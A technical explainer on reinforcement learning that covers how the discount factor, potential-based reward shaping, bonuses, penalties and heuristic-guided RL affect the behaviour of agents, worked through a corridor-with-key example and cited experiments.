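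In the corridor without the left reward, the values of the two actions differ by a factor of γ² in every square. With c = 1 and a large k, the gap between them on the logarithmic scale is therefore −2 ln γ everywhere. At γ = 0.9, this gap is 0.21, while the gap on the ordinary scale ranges from 1.9 down to 0.0038. In states more than roughly k steps from a reward of 1, distant rewards become hard to distinguish again.

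When outcomes are random, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so a learner that averaged logarithms would underestimate values. The algorithm therefore averages on the ordinary scale first, with a separate small step size, and then updates on the logarithmic scale. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the algorithm learns the values of gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains when choosing an action.

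On the chain, logarithmic Q-learning with k = 200 performed well at all discounts, including those where ordinary Q-learning had failed. This supports the explanation that unequal gaps caused the failures, because the method makes the gaps more even without changing the optimal policy. The support is only partial, because performance was good even though the gaps in the learned losses stayed uneven. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that uneven gaps matter less for losses because avoiding a penalty rarely requires planning far ahead.

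They also added the method to DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. When they tried different discounts on six of the games, DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at γ = 0.96, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 25. They report strong results at 0.96 across the full set. Discounts of 0.1 and 0.5 gave no overall improvement on the six games, and they suspected that DQN's other settings no longer suited such low values. They also doubted that a smaller metric gap alone explained the results at 0.96. These 2019 results show that a lower discount could work with an early deep learning algorithm, but they are weak evidence about the best discount for newer methods.

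Logarithmic Q-learning does not help when a low discount factor changes which policy is optimal. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, it converges to the same action values as ordinary Q-learning, and taking the logarithm preserves the order of those values. With the left reward back in the corridor, going left is still the best plan at γ = 0.9, so a better learner only turns left more reliably. To make the key worth fetching, the designer has to raise the discount factor or change the rewards.

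### Gathering information as a subgoal

Collecting information is another subgoal that pays only later. A medical test costs money and cures nobody by itself, but it can lead to a better diagnosis. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested how discounting affects agents that must decide when to stop gathering information and act. Their three main tasks have this structure:

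- **Diagnosis.** The agent has to identify one of four conditions. It has two tests, each 80% accurate at a cost of 1. A correct diagnosis pays 10 and a wrong one costs 50.
- **Bandit.** One of four options pays 10 and the others pay 1. Inspecting an option costs 0.5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time.
- **Tiger.** The agent chooses between two doors, and a wrong choice costs 100 while the right one pays 10. It can first listen, at a cost of 1, for a clue that is 85% accurate.

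The experiment compared two planners with the same search method and the same exact knowledge of the probabilities. One maximised reward alone, while the other maximised reward plus a bonus for reducing uncertainty, worth one unit of reward per nat. A nat is a unit of information, and learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers provides about 0.69 nats. The table gives the percentage of correct final choices over 500 episodes per setting.

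| Task and planner | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with information bonus | 86.4 | 89.2 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Diagnosis, reward only | 88.0 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Bandit, with information bonus | 59.2 | 60.4 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Bandit, reward only | 64.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| Tiger, with information bonus | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Tiger, reward only | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

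At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the information bonus gave no clear advantage in Diagnosis or Bandit. With 500 episodes, chance could easily produce the small differences in Diagnosis. At γ = 0.99, the planner with the bonus led by 7 percentage points in Diagnosis and 22 in Bandit. It also gathered more information, with about 10 tests per diagnosis instead of 6, and 5 inspections in Bandit instead of 2. These results contradict a passage in the paper that describes performance as robust across all four discounts.

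Cooper and Velasquez argue that the change occurs because a low discount cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs. This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, because at γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, about twice the number of tests in a successful diagnosis. The planners also searched only three steps ahead in Diagnosis and two in Bandit, so rewards beyond that depth could not affect the planners' choices at any discount.

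The loss of value from waiting is a more likely explanation. When the agent is nearly sure of earning 10, one more observation delays that reward by a step, which lowers its discounted value by about 0.5 at γ = 0.95 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99. A single answer with 80% accuracy provides at most 0.19 nats of information. The bonus can therefore outweigh the loss at 0.99 but not at 0.95, which would explain the sharp change between the two. In Tiger, the penalty for a mistake is so large that listening remains worthwhile at all four discounts, with or without a bonus.

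More correct answers did not always bring much more reward. At γ = 0.99, the planner with the bonus averaged −1.56 in Diagnosis against −1.65 for the reward-only planner, because the extra tests offset most of the reward gained from better diagnoses. In Bandit, where inspections reduce the reward less, it averaged 6.23 against 5.53. Both planners had an exact model and learned nothing from data, so a weak learning signal can't explain the effect of the discount. The lower discounts changed which plan scored best, and a logarithmic scale would not undo that change.

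## Why potential-based shaping leaves the horizon unchanged

At γ = 0.9, going left is the better plan in the corridor, so a perfect learner leaves the key where it is. An obvious remedy is to pay the agent for progress towards the key, and the best-known safe way of doing this is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. Every step from s to s′ then pays an extra

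F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping is safe because it cannot change which policies are optimal. It therefore cannot make fetching the key optimal for an agent whose discount factor is too low.

### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the task's rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

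[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount weight, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, so the sum telescopes. The last potential's term, γ^T·Φ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows if the process never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. If episodes end, setting the potential of terminal states to zero removes this term.

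The shaping rewards therefore add −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return from s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The cancellation requires the γ in F to equal the training discount.

The argument holds for any starting state, so the shaped values are V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Action gaps don't change either, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state.

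The proof does not require the potentials to be sensible. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential function is wrong. The designer can also revise the potentials during training, an extension that Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). Each step must then use the potential of s at the time the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ at the time the agent arrives.

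### A large potential on the key

Suppose the designer gives a potential of 1,000 to every non-terminal state in which the agent holds the key, and 0 to every other state. At γ = 0.9, the plan of fetching the key and opening the door brings these shaping rewards:

| Part of the plan | Shaping reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping onto the key (step 20) | +900 | +121.58 |
| Carrying the key (steps 21 to 59) | −100 per step | −119.58 |
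| Opening the door (step 60) | −1,000 | −2.00 |
| Whole plan | | 0 |

The agent receives 900 for picking up the key, then loses 100 for every step on which it keeps the key and the rest of the bonus at the door. The plan is still worth 0.020, compared with 0.656 for going left. A potential of a million would multiply every shaping reward by 1,000, but their discounted sum would still be zero.

Potentials based on the task's true long-run values don't change the preferred action either. With no discount, the best plan earns 10 from every square in the corridor, so a designer might set Φ = 10 in all non-terminal states. At γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of going right from 0.020 to −9.980 and the value of going left from 0.656 to −9.344, so going left is still better by 0.636.

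The corridor's threshold of γ ≈ 0.959 therefore applies with any potential. At γ = 0.99, even a badly placed potential can't stop a perfect learner from going to the door. At γ = 0.9, no potential can stop it from turning left either. The planning loss also stays the same, because the optimal policy does.

### Whether other shaping rewards can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward that is not potential-based makes a suboptimal policy optimal for some transitions and task rewards. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore cannot be sure that any other additive form will preserve the optimal policy.

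The original proof assumed that the environment's transitions could be arbitrary. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened the converse in *Calculus on MDPs*. Their version needs weaker assumptions about the transitions, according to *Reward Shaping*.

Despite the converse, other shaping rewards can still be safe in a particular environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has safe shaping rewards that are not differences of potentials. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, for example, a flat bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key, never subtracted later, leaves the door as the best plan because it only adds to the value of a plan that was already optimal.

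Adding rewards can change what a perfect learner does at γ = 0.9 only if some of those rewards are not potential-based, and the designer then loses the general guarantee.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping can still change how fast an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how this happens in tabular Q-learning by comparing two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with action values Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their tables throughout learning.

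The proof is by induction. Suppose the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, so the second learner's entries are still higher by Φ(s). After a step from s to s′ with reward r, each learner adjusts its value for (s, a) in proportion to an error:

- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
- without shaping: r + γ·max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Here Q is the first learner's table. In the second line, Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can be moved outside the maximum. The two errors are therefore equal, and so the next change is the same.

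The two learners also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between action values in a state. This is true of always taking the action with the highest estimated value, and of ε-greedy selection, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. Wiewiora concludes that designers who use a table might as well initialize its values to Φ and skip the shaping rewards. He says the result extends to related methods such as Sarsa, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks.

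A starting guess can help a great deal when the action gap is small. In the corridor without the left reward at γ = 0.9, going right is optimal, but the action gap at the start is only 0.0038. A learner that starts from zero learns nothing about direction until the door's value has propagated back to the start. If Φ is the number of steps of progress along the route to the door, from 0 at the start to 59 just before the door, the first step right gives a shaping reward of 0.9 and the first step left gives −0.9. This difference of 1.8 is nearly 500 times the action gap, and the agent observes it as soon as it has tried both moves.

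The head start fades as the estimates approach their correct values, because the difference between the two actions' estimated values falls back to 0.0038. A learner with errors larger than this could find the door early and still stop taking the route later.

With the left reward back in place, the same potential can send a learner with γ = 0.9 to the right early in training, because the starting guess favours the door. If training continues and the values converge, the agent settles on the left turn, which has the higher discounted return. A designer who saw the early behaviour might wrongly conclude that shaping had lengthened the horizon.

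Ng and colleagues constructed potentials based on subgoals as well as distance. Klassen describes one experiment in which an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag by a fifth of the estimated number of steps from start to goal. The agent received a reward of −1 per step with no discounting, so collecting the flags was already optimal, and the potential only had to help the agent discover this.

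*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) shows that shaping also gives other algorithms a head start. In value iteration, a potential close to the true values reduces the initial error, so fewer sweeps are needed. Halving the initial error saves about 7 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. In policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, shaping is equivalent to subtracting Φ(s) from the estimated returns as a baseline. A baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged but can make them less noisy.

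A poorly chosen potential can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora cites results showing that, when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep the growth polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries others.

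### How γ affects the size and sign of the payments

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping reward into two parts:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), rewards progress. The remaining term of the shaping reward, (γ − 1)Φ(s′), depends only on the state the agent reaches, so the agent receives it even without making progress. An agent that stays in a state with potential c receives (γ − 1)c per step. At γ = 0.9, this is −1 for c = 10 and +1 for c = −10. At γ = 0.99, it is −0.1 and +0.1.

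Adding a constant to every potential therefore changes the shaping rewards, although it doesn't change which states the designer prefers. The table compares two potentials for the corridor at γ = 0.9. The first is the progress made along the route, as before, and the second is minus the number of steps remaining, which is always 60 lower than the first.

| Step | Φ = progress made | Φ = −(steps remaining) |
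|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | +0.9 | +6.9 |
| Left from the start | −0.9 | +5.1 |
| Right from the key | −1.1 | +4.9 |
| Left from the key, carrying it | −2.9 | +3.1 |

In both columns, moving right gives 1.8 more reward than moving left. But a learner whose values all start at zero compares the first action it tries with one it hasn't tried. In the last column, every step gives a positive reward, so whichever action the agent tries first looks better than the other, and a greedy agent repeats it even if it leads away from the door. In the middle column, moving right from the key gives a reward of −1.1, so the correct action looks worse than an untried one.

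Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse this effect in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When the potential is positive, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)·(1−γ)/γ, which is a ninth of the current potential at γ = 0.9. If the potential rises by 1 per step, the corridor's shaping rewards for progress are negative once the agent has advanced more than 9 steps.

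The starting action values also affect the first updates. If they all equal Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only if its shaped reward exceeds (1−γ)Q₀. Müller and Kudenko propose adding b/(γ−1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for every step except one that ends the episode. They choose b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's usual reward per step. This cancels the effect of both the starting values and the step reward on the first updates.

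One test of the shift, b, used a tabular Q-learner on a grid, where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. The discount was 0.95, the starting Q-values were −1, 0 or 1, and the potential was based on the exact distance to the goal. When the goal gave the only reward, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting Q-values. For starting Q-values of 1, the matching b is 0.05 per step.

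When every step had a reward of −1, again only one choice of b led to the optimal policy. Some of the five runs learned very quickly and others didn't learn at all. The likely cause is the step that ends an episode. At γ = 0.95, b = 1 lowers the potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode, wherever the agent is. Episodes also ended after 250 steps, and Müller and Kudenko report that some agents kept returning to squares where earlier episodes had timed out.

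They then trained DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, ten times per setting at γ = 0.99.

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. Every step costs 1, and the potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts for a step reward of −1.
- **Cart Pole.** The agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright. Shifts of zero or less learned faster than DQN without shaping and reached better policies. Positive shifts did almost as badly as possible. At this discount, b = 1 adds 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls, which may explain the failure.

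In theory, none of these shifts affects a perfect learner, provided terminal potentials are zero. The experiments show that the shifts can determine whether a real learner succeeds within a given amount of training. The exact value mattered less in Cart Pole than in the grid, so in deep learning the formula is a better guide to the sign of the shift than to its size.

Shifting the potential doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents to reach a goal on a grid while seeing only a small area around them, with ten runs per setting. In one task, some agents got stuck in loops when the potential was minus the shortest-path distance to the goal. This potential rewards agents for standing still, but a shift that turned the reward into a penalty didn't stop the loops. In another task, with a single gap in a line of lava, the shortest-path potential sped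 up learning, while a potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit over no shaping. In theory, both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, apart from a small effect of the time limit.

### What happens when an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^T·Φ(s_T), which depends on where the episode ends and therefore on the policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

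Grześ solves this problem by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops, even if a time limit stopped it. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. Omitting the shaping reward on the final step would not be enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end could cause the same problem.

With this correction, the final step adds −Φ(s) to the task reward, so if potentials are negative, the agent receives a bonus for ending the episode, however it ends. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the example of an agent halfway to the goal in the lava task, where the straight-line potential is about −0.5. Stepping into the lava gives about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or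 reaches the goal. But early in training, the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths.

Many programs stop episodes after H steps without resetting the potential. Canonaco and colleagues study the leftover γ^H·Φ(s_H) that remains in the return. In the corridor, it can reward the agent for ending with the key instead of using it. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that every non-terminal state in which the agent holds the key has a potential of 12, and that training episodes stop after 70 steps. The door's potential is zero because it is a terminal state. From the start, the plans are now worth the following:

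| Plan | Task reward, discounted | Leftover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Fetch the key and open the door | 5.53 | 0 | 5.53 |
| Fetch the key and walk about until time runs out | 0 | 12 × 0.99⁷⁰ = 5.94 | 5.94 |

The best plan is now to pick up the key and never open the door, although γ = 0.99 was high enough for the original task. This happens with any potential above about 11.2.

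Canonaco and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a single goal, the leftover doesn't change the ordering of policies that reach the goal within H steps. Their conclusion that designers can ignore the leftover in such tasks if the goal is reachable in time is too broad. Even without the left reward, the agent in the example prefers to carry the key around, and the theorem doesn't cover this plan because it never reaches the door. The conclusion is safer if the goal has the highest potential and keeps it when the episode ends there.

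For other tasks, they show that a long enough limit preserves the optimal policy, because γ^H shrinks as H grows. The limit has to exceed

log_γ [ (V_best − V_second) / (Φ_max + R_max/(1−γ)) ]

where V_best and V_second are the values of the best and second-best policies, and Φ_max and R_max are the largest potential and reward. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the second-best policy is to go left if we count only policies that take one fixed action in each state. The formula then asks for at least 538 steps. In fact 78 are enough, because the leftover has by then fallen to 5.48, just below the value of the door.

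The required limit also grows with the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999, opening the door is worth 9.43 from the start, and a potential of 12 remaining at the limit would be worth more than that, after discounting, for any limit up to 241 steps. Resetting the potential to zero at the limit, as Grześ recommends, works for any episode length. In the 70-step example, the agent then loses 12 on the last step if it still holds the key, so carrying the key around is worth nothing and opening the door is again the best plan.

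## Shaping rewards that do make up for a short horizon

A bonus for picking up the key can make an agent with γ = 0.9 go right, provided the designer never takes it back. This bonus isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is optimal. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the size of the bonus, the discount factor and the other rewards in the corridor.

### A one-time bonus for the key

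Suppose the agent receives a bonus b the first time it steps onto the key's square. The bonus comes on step 20 and has weight γ¹⁹, so fetching the key and opening the door is worth bγ¹⁹ + 10γ⁵⁹, against γ⁴ for going left. The right-hand plan is better if

b > γ⁻¹⁵ − 10γ⁴⁰

At γ = 0.9 the bonus has to exceed 4.71, nearly five times the small competing reward. Once the agent has the key, it continues to the door as it would without a bonus.

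When γ is below 0.1^(1/15), or about 0.858, an agent standing at the key prefers the small reward on the left to the door. A large enough bonus still draws the agent to the key, but the agent then walks 25 steps back to the small reward.

| γ | Smallest bonus that makes the key worth fetching | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.4 | Turns back to the left reward |
| 0.85 | 11.4 | Turns back to the left reward |
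| 0.9 | 4.71 | Opens the door |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | Opens the door |
| 0.96 | None needed | Opens the door |

A designer therefore has to tune the bonus to one discount factor. A bonus of 5 works at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.89, where it must exceed 5.65. The designer also has to know the size and position of the left reward, even though that reward has nothing to do with the key.

A bonus chosen for a low discount can do harm if the designer later raises γ. Suppose a second route leads to the door's reward in 20 steps, with no key and no risk. At γ = 0.99, this route is worth 8.26 and the key route is worth 5.53. A bonus of 5 for the key raises the key route's value to 9.66, so the agent chooses it and takes 40 unnecessary steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which trajectories an agent prefers.

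### Bonuses the agent can collect again

The problem gets much worse if the program mistakenly gives the bonus every time the agent steps onto the key's square, because the agent can then step off and back on to collect it every two steps. For an agent that has just picked up the key, doing this forever is worth bγ/(1−γ²), while going to the door is worth 10γ³⁹. The table shows both values for a bonus of only 0.1.

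| γ | Collecting the bonus forever | Going to the door | Largest bonus that doesn't cause looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 4.97 | 6.76 | 0.136 |
| 0.999 | 49.97 | 9.62 | 0.019 |

At γ = 0.9 the agent loops because the door is so far away that its reward is heavily discounted. At γ = 0.999 the door keeps almost all its value, but so do hundreds of future bonuses. The agent goes to the door only at the middle setting, and even at the most favourable discount, about 0.975, it does so only if the repeatable bonus is no more than 0.19.

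No repeatable bonus solves the original problem at γ = 0.9. The bonus would have to exceed 0.92 to draw the agent away from the left reward at the start, but any bonus above 0.035 keeps the agent at the key once it is there.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Bahrpeyma explains that potential-based shaping prevents this because no policy can raise its total return by looping, even though single steps of a loop can still bring a positive shaping reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* adds that rewards given on every step can favour longer trajectories, so an agent may put off finishing a task to keep collecting them.

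### A standing penalty until the key is taken

The designer can also charge the agent a penalty c on every step until it has the key. This resembles anxiety about an unfinished job, in that acting brings relief rather than a prize. If the penalty never stops, it costs c/(1−γ) in total. If it stops after step T, it costs c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ). The gain from stopping it is therefore

cγᵀ/(1−γ)

Stopping a penalty of c per step after step T is worth exactly as much as a one-time bonus of γc/(1−γ) on step T, so the benefit shrinks with distance just as a bonus does. At γ = 0.9, stopping the penalty after 20 steps gains the agent 1.22c, while stopping it after 60 steps gains only 0.018c. The equivalent bonus is 9c at γ = 0.9 and 99c at γ = 0.99.

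In the corridor, the effect of the penalty depends on whether it continues after the agent leaves by the left exit. If it does, the agent can escape it only by taking the key. Going right is then better for any c above 0.52 at γ = 0.9, and for any c above 0.046 at γ = 0.95. Because the episode ends at the exit, the designer has to add the remaining penalties to the last step as a single penalty of γc/(1−γ).

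If leaving ends the penalty, the penalty makes the left exit more attractive, because going left stops it after 5 steps and taking the key stops it only after 20. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.52 per step increases the left-hand plan's lead in discounted return from 0.64 to 3.07. Even at γ = 0.99, where the agent would go to the door without shaping, a penalty above 0.34 per step makes it turn left.

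Penalties do have an advantage in exploration. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalising every action is enough to make the search for a goal tractable for a learner with no initial knowledge. Initial values of zero are then too high, so the penalty has the same effect as high starting values.

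This advantage affects how the learner finds the goal but doesn't lengthen the horizon. If an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal on step T, its discounted return is γᵀ⁻¹. If it instead receives −1 on every step through step T, its return is −(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ). Each return is a positive multiple of γᵀ plus a constant, so the two rank all plans in the same order, including plans with random outcomes.

This explains why Koenig and Liu find that, with discounting, neither form guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal. They describe a discounting agent as optimistic about uncertain outcomes, because arriving early raises γᵀ more than arriving late by the same amount lowers it. At γ = 0.98, a penalty on every step would not keep such an agent out of the corridor's collapsing side passage. They propose fixing this by deleting selected states before an ordinary planner solves the task.

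### Shaping with the wrong discount

A shaping reward based on a potential can also lengthen the horizon if the designer computes it with a different discount from the one used in training. Suppose the shaping reward uses the task discount γ_task, while the agent trains with a lower discount γ. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

γ_task·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_task − γ)·Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is potential-based shaping at the training discount, so it can't change the optimal policy. The agent also receives (γ_task − γ)·Φ(s′) on each step. This extra term does not cancel along the path, and it can make an agent with a short horizon pursue a distant reward.

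A one-time bonus is a simple case. Let the potential be 0 until the agent takes the key and b from then on, even after the episode ends. With γ_task = 1, the shaping reward is the change in potential, so the agent receives b on picking up the key and nothing afterwards. By the identity, this has the same effect as paying (1−γ)b on the pickup step and on every later step. Discounted back to the pickup, those payments add up to b. The reward functions in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also lack the correction for discounting, so the optimal policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

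If the potential equals V*, the true optimal value at the task discount, the extra payment makes up for the whole difference between the two horizons. To see this, remove the harmless part in brackets and write the training reward as r + (γ_task − γ)·V*(s′). Then suppose that V* is also the optimal value in the training problem. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes

max over a of E[ r + (γ_task − γ)·V*(s′) + γ·V*(s′) ] = max over a of E[ r + γ_task·V*(s′) ] = V*(s)

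The terms in γ cancel, so V* solves the training problem's equation at any training discount, and the same actions are optimal in both problems. Even an agent with γ = 0 acts optimally, because the reward for reaching the next state already includes the value of everything that comes later.

In the corridor with a task discount of 0.99 and a training discount of 0.9, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.09·V*(s′) on each step. Going to the door is then worth 5.53 from the start, the same as at γ = 0.99, while going straight to the left reward is worth 2.33. The action gap between a first step right and a first step left is 0.110, also the same as at γ = 0.99. Training at γ = 0.99 instead would require the learner to propagate the door's value back over 60 steps.

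The argument needs care when the task discount is 1. V* is then 10 on every square of the corridor, and an agent training at γ = 0.9 receives 1 on every step until the episode ends. Pacing back and forth forever gives it a discounted return of 1/(1−0.9) = 10, the same as going to the door. An algorithm could therefore produce either policy, although pacing earns no task reward and going to the door earns 10.

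A designer who knew V* exactly would not need to train the agent, since it could just move to the best next state. The method is therefore useful only if a rough estimate of V* is good enough.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm that they call HuRL. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess of the optimal value of each state, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent then learns with

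- a lower discount: γ = λ·γ_task
- a changed reward: r + (1−λ)·γ_task·h(s′)

Since (1−λ)·γ_task equals γ_task − γ, the added term is the same extra reward as before, with h as the potential. At λ = 1 the agent solves the original task, and at λ = 0 it considers only the next reward and the heuristic value of the next state. With h = 0, the method reduces to training with a lower discount factor.

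HuRL works with many existing learning algorithms. The agent gathers experience in the real environment, HuRL changes the rewards in the stored data, and the learner trains on the changed data with the lower discount. Episodes keep their original length, so the agent still visits distant states. The base algorithm must learn good actions in all the states the agent visits, as Q-learning does, because one that optimised only the return from the starting state could learn only a good first move at λ = 0. The designer can raise λ as the agent gathers data, so that learning gradually relies less on the guess and more on experience.

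#### Bias and regret

Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's loss in the original task is exactly the sum of two terms. The regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the changed rewards and lower discount. The bias measures the loss from training on a changed problem:

Bias = [V*(d₀) − Ṽ*(d₀)] + γ_task(1−λ)/(1−γ_task) · E[ h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′) ]

Here V* is the optimal value in the original task, Ṽ* is the optimal value in the changed task, and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. E is an average over the states the policy reaches, with discounted weights. A smaller λ shortens the horizon and makes the regret easier to reduce with limited data, but it also increases the effect of errors in h.

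If h equals V*, the bias is zero for every λ. In the corridor with h = 0, a perfect learner with γ = 0.9 turns left and loses 4.57 at a task discount of 0.99, all of it from bias because the learner has no regret.

If h is within ε of V* in every state, the bias is at most ε·(1−γ)²/(1−γ_task)², where γ is the training discount. For a training discount of 0.9 and a task discount of 0.99, this is 100ε, so an error of 0.1 could in the worst case lose as much as the door is worth. The bound also holds if h is within ε of V* after adding a constant, because adding the same number to h in every state changes neither the bias nor the regret. In an episodic task, the constant would also have to be added to h after the episode ends.

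Cheng and colleagues infer that only the ordering of the states matters, but their theorem does not establish this. Suppose the designer guesses one tenth of the true value for every square of the corridor. The guesses rank the squares correctly, but at γ = 0.9 going left is worth 0.82 and going right 0.57, so the agent turns left.

Guesses of a state's value that are too low are generally safer than guesses that are too high. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, the best action's reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least h(s). With such a heuristic, the second part of the bias can't be positive. The true value function of any policy, even a poor one, is improvable. Preferring low guesses reverses the usual advice in planning, where search algorithms such as A* rely on heuristics that never underestimate how good a state is.

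#### A ten-state chain

A small example shows that the values of a poor policy can still be a good guide. The agent starts in the third of ten states in a row. It can take two steps left for a reward of 0.1, but the better plan at γ = 0.9 is to go right, past a penalty of 0.2. With λ = 0.5 and no heuristic, the training discount is 0.45, which makes the agent very short-sighted.

Cheng and colleagues tried two heuristics. The first was the value function of the short-sighted policy. With λ = 0.5 it again led to a bad policy, although the agent found the optimal one as λ approached 1. The second was the value function of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the start state than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as V*, and λ = 0.5 was enough for optimal behaviour.

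The corridor shows the same effect. Without discounting, an agent that moves at random earns more on average after a first step right than after a first step left, and its average keeps rising along the route to the key and then to the door. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the higher average would therefore reach the door while looking only one step ahead.

#### Tests on simulated robots

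The main tests used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, to learn five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 on every step until it got there. The heuristic was based on the distance between the arm's tip and the target. The other four tasks gave frequent rewards. For these, Cheng and colleagues collected about 500,000 steps of data with 50 policies saved during earlier SAC training, and fitted a network to predict the returns. In these four tasks, every learner except plain SAC also started from a policy that imitated the data.

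Over 30 random seeds per task, HuRL with an informative heuristic generally learned faster than the alternatives.

- In the arm task, HuRL reached the best performance much sooner, while SAC struggled with or without potential-based shaping. The training discount was 0.45, half the task's 0.9.
- In the other tasks HuRL also learned faster, but the gain on one robot, HalfCheetah, was minor, and on another, Swimmer, learning may have settled on a worse policy.
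- Lowering the discount with no heuristic did not improve on SAC with the imitation start.
- Potential-based shaping with the original discount did worse than no shaping.

On the one-legged robot Hopper, the best λ was about 0.95, which cut the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98, which supports the claim that the shorter horizon caused the faster learning.

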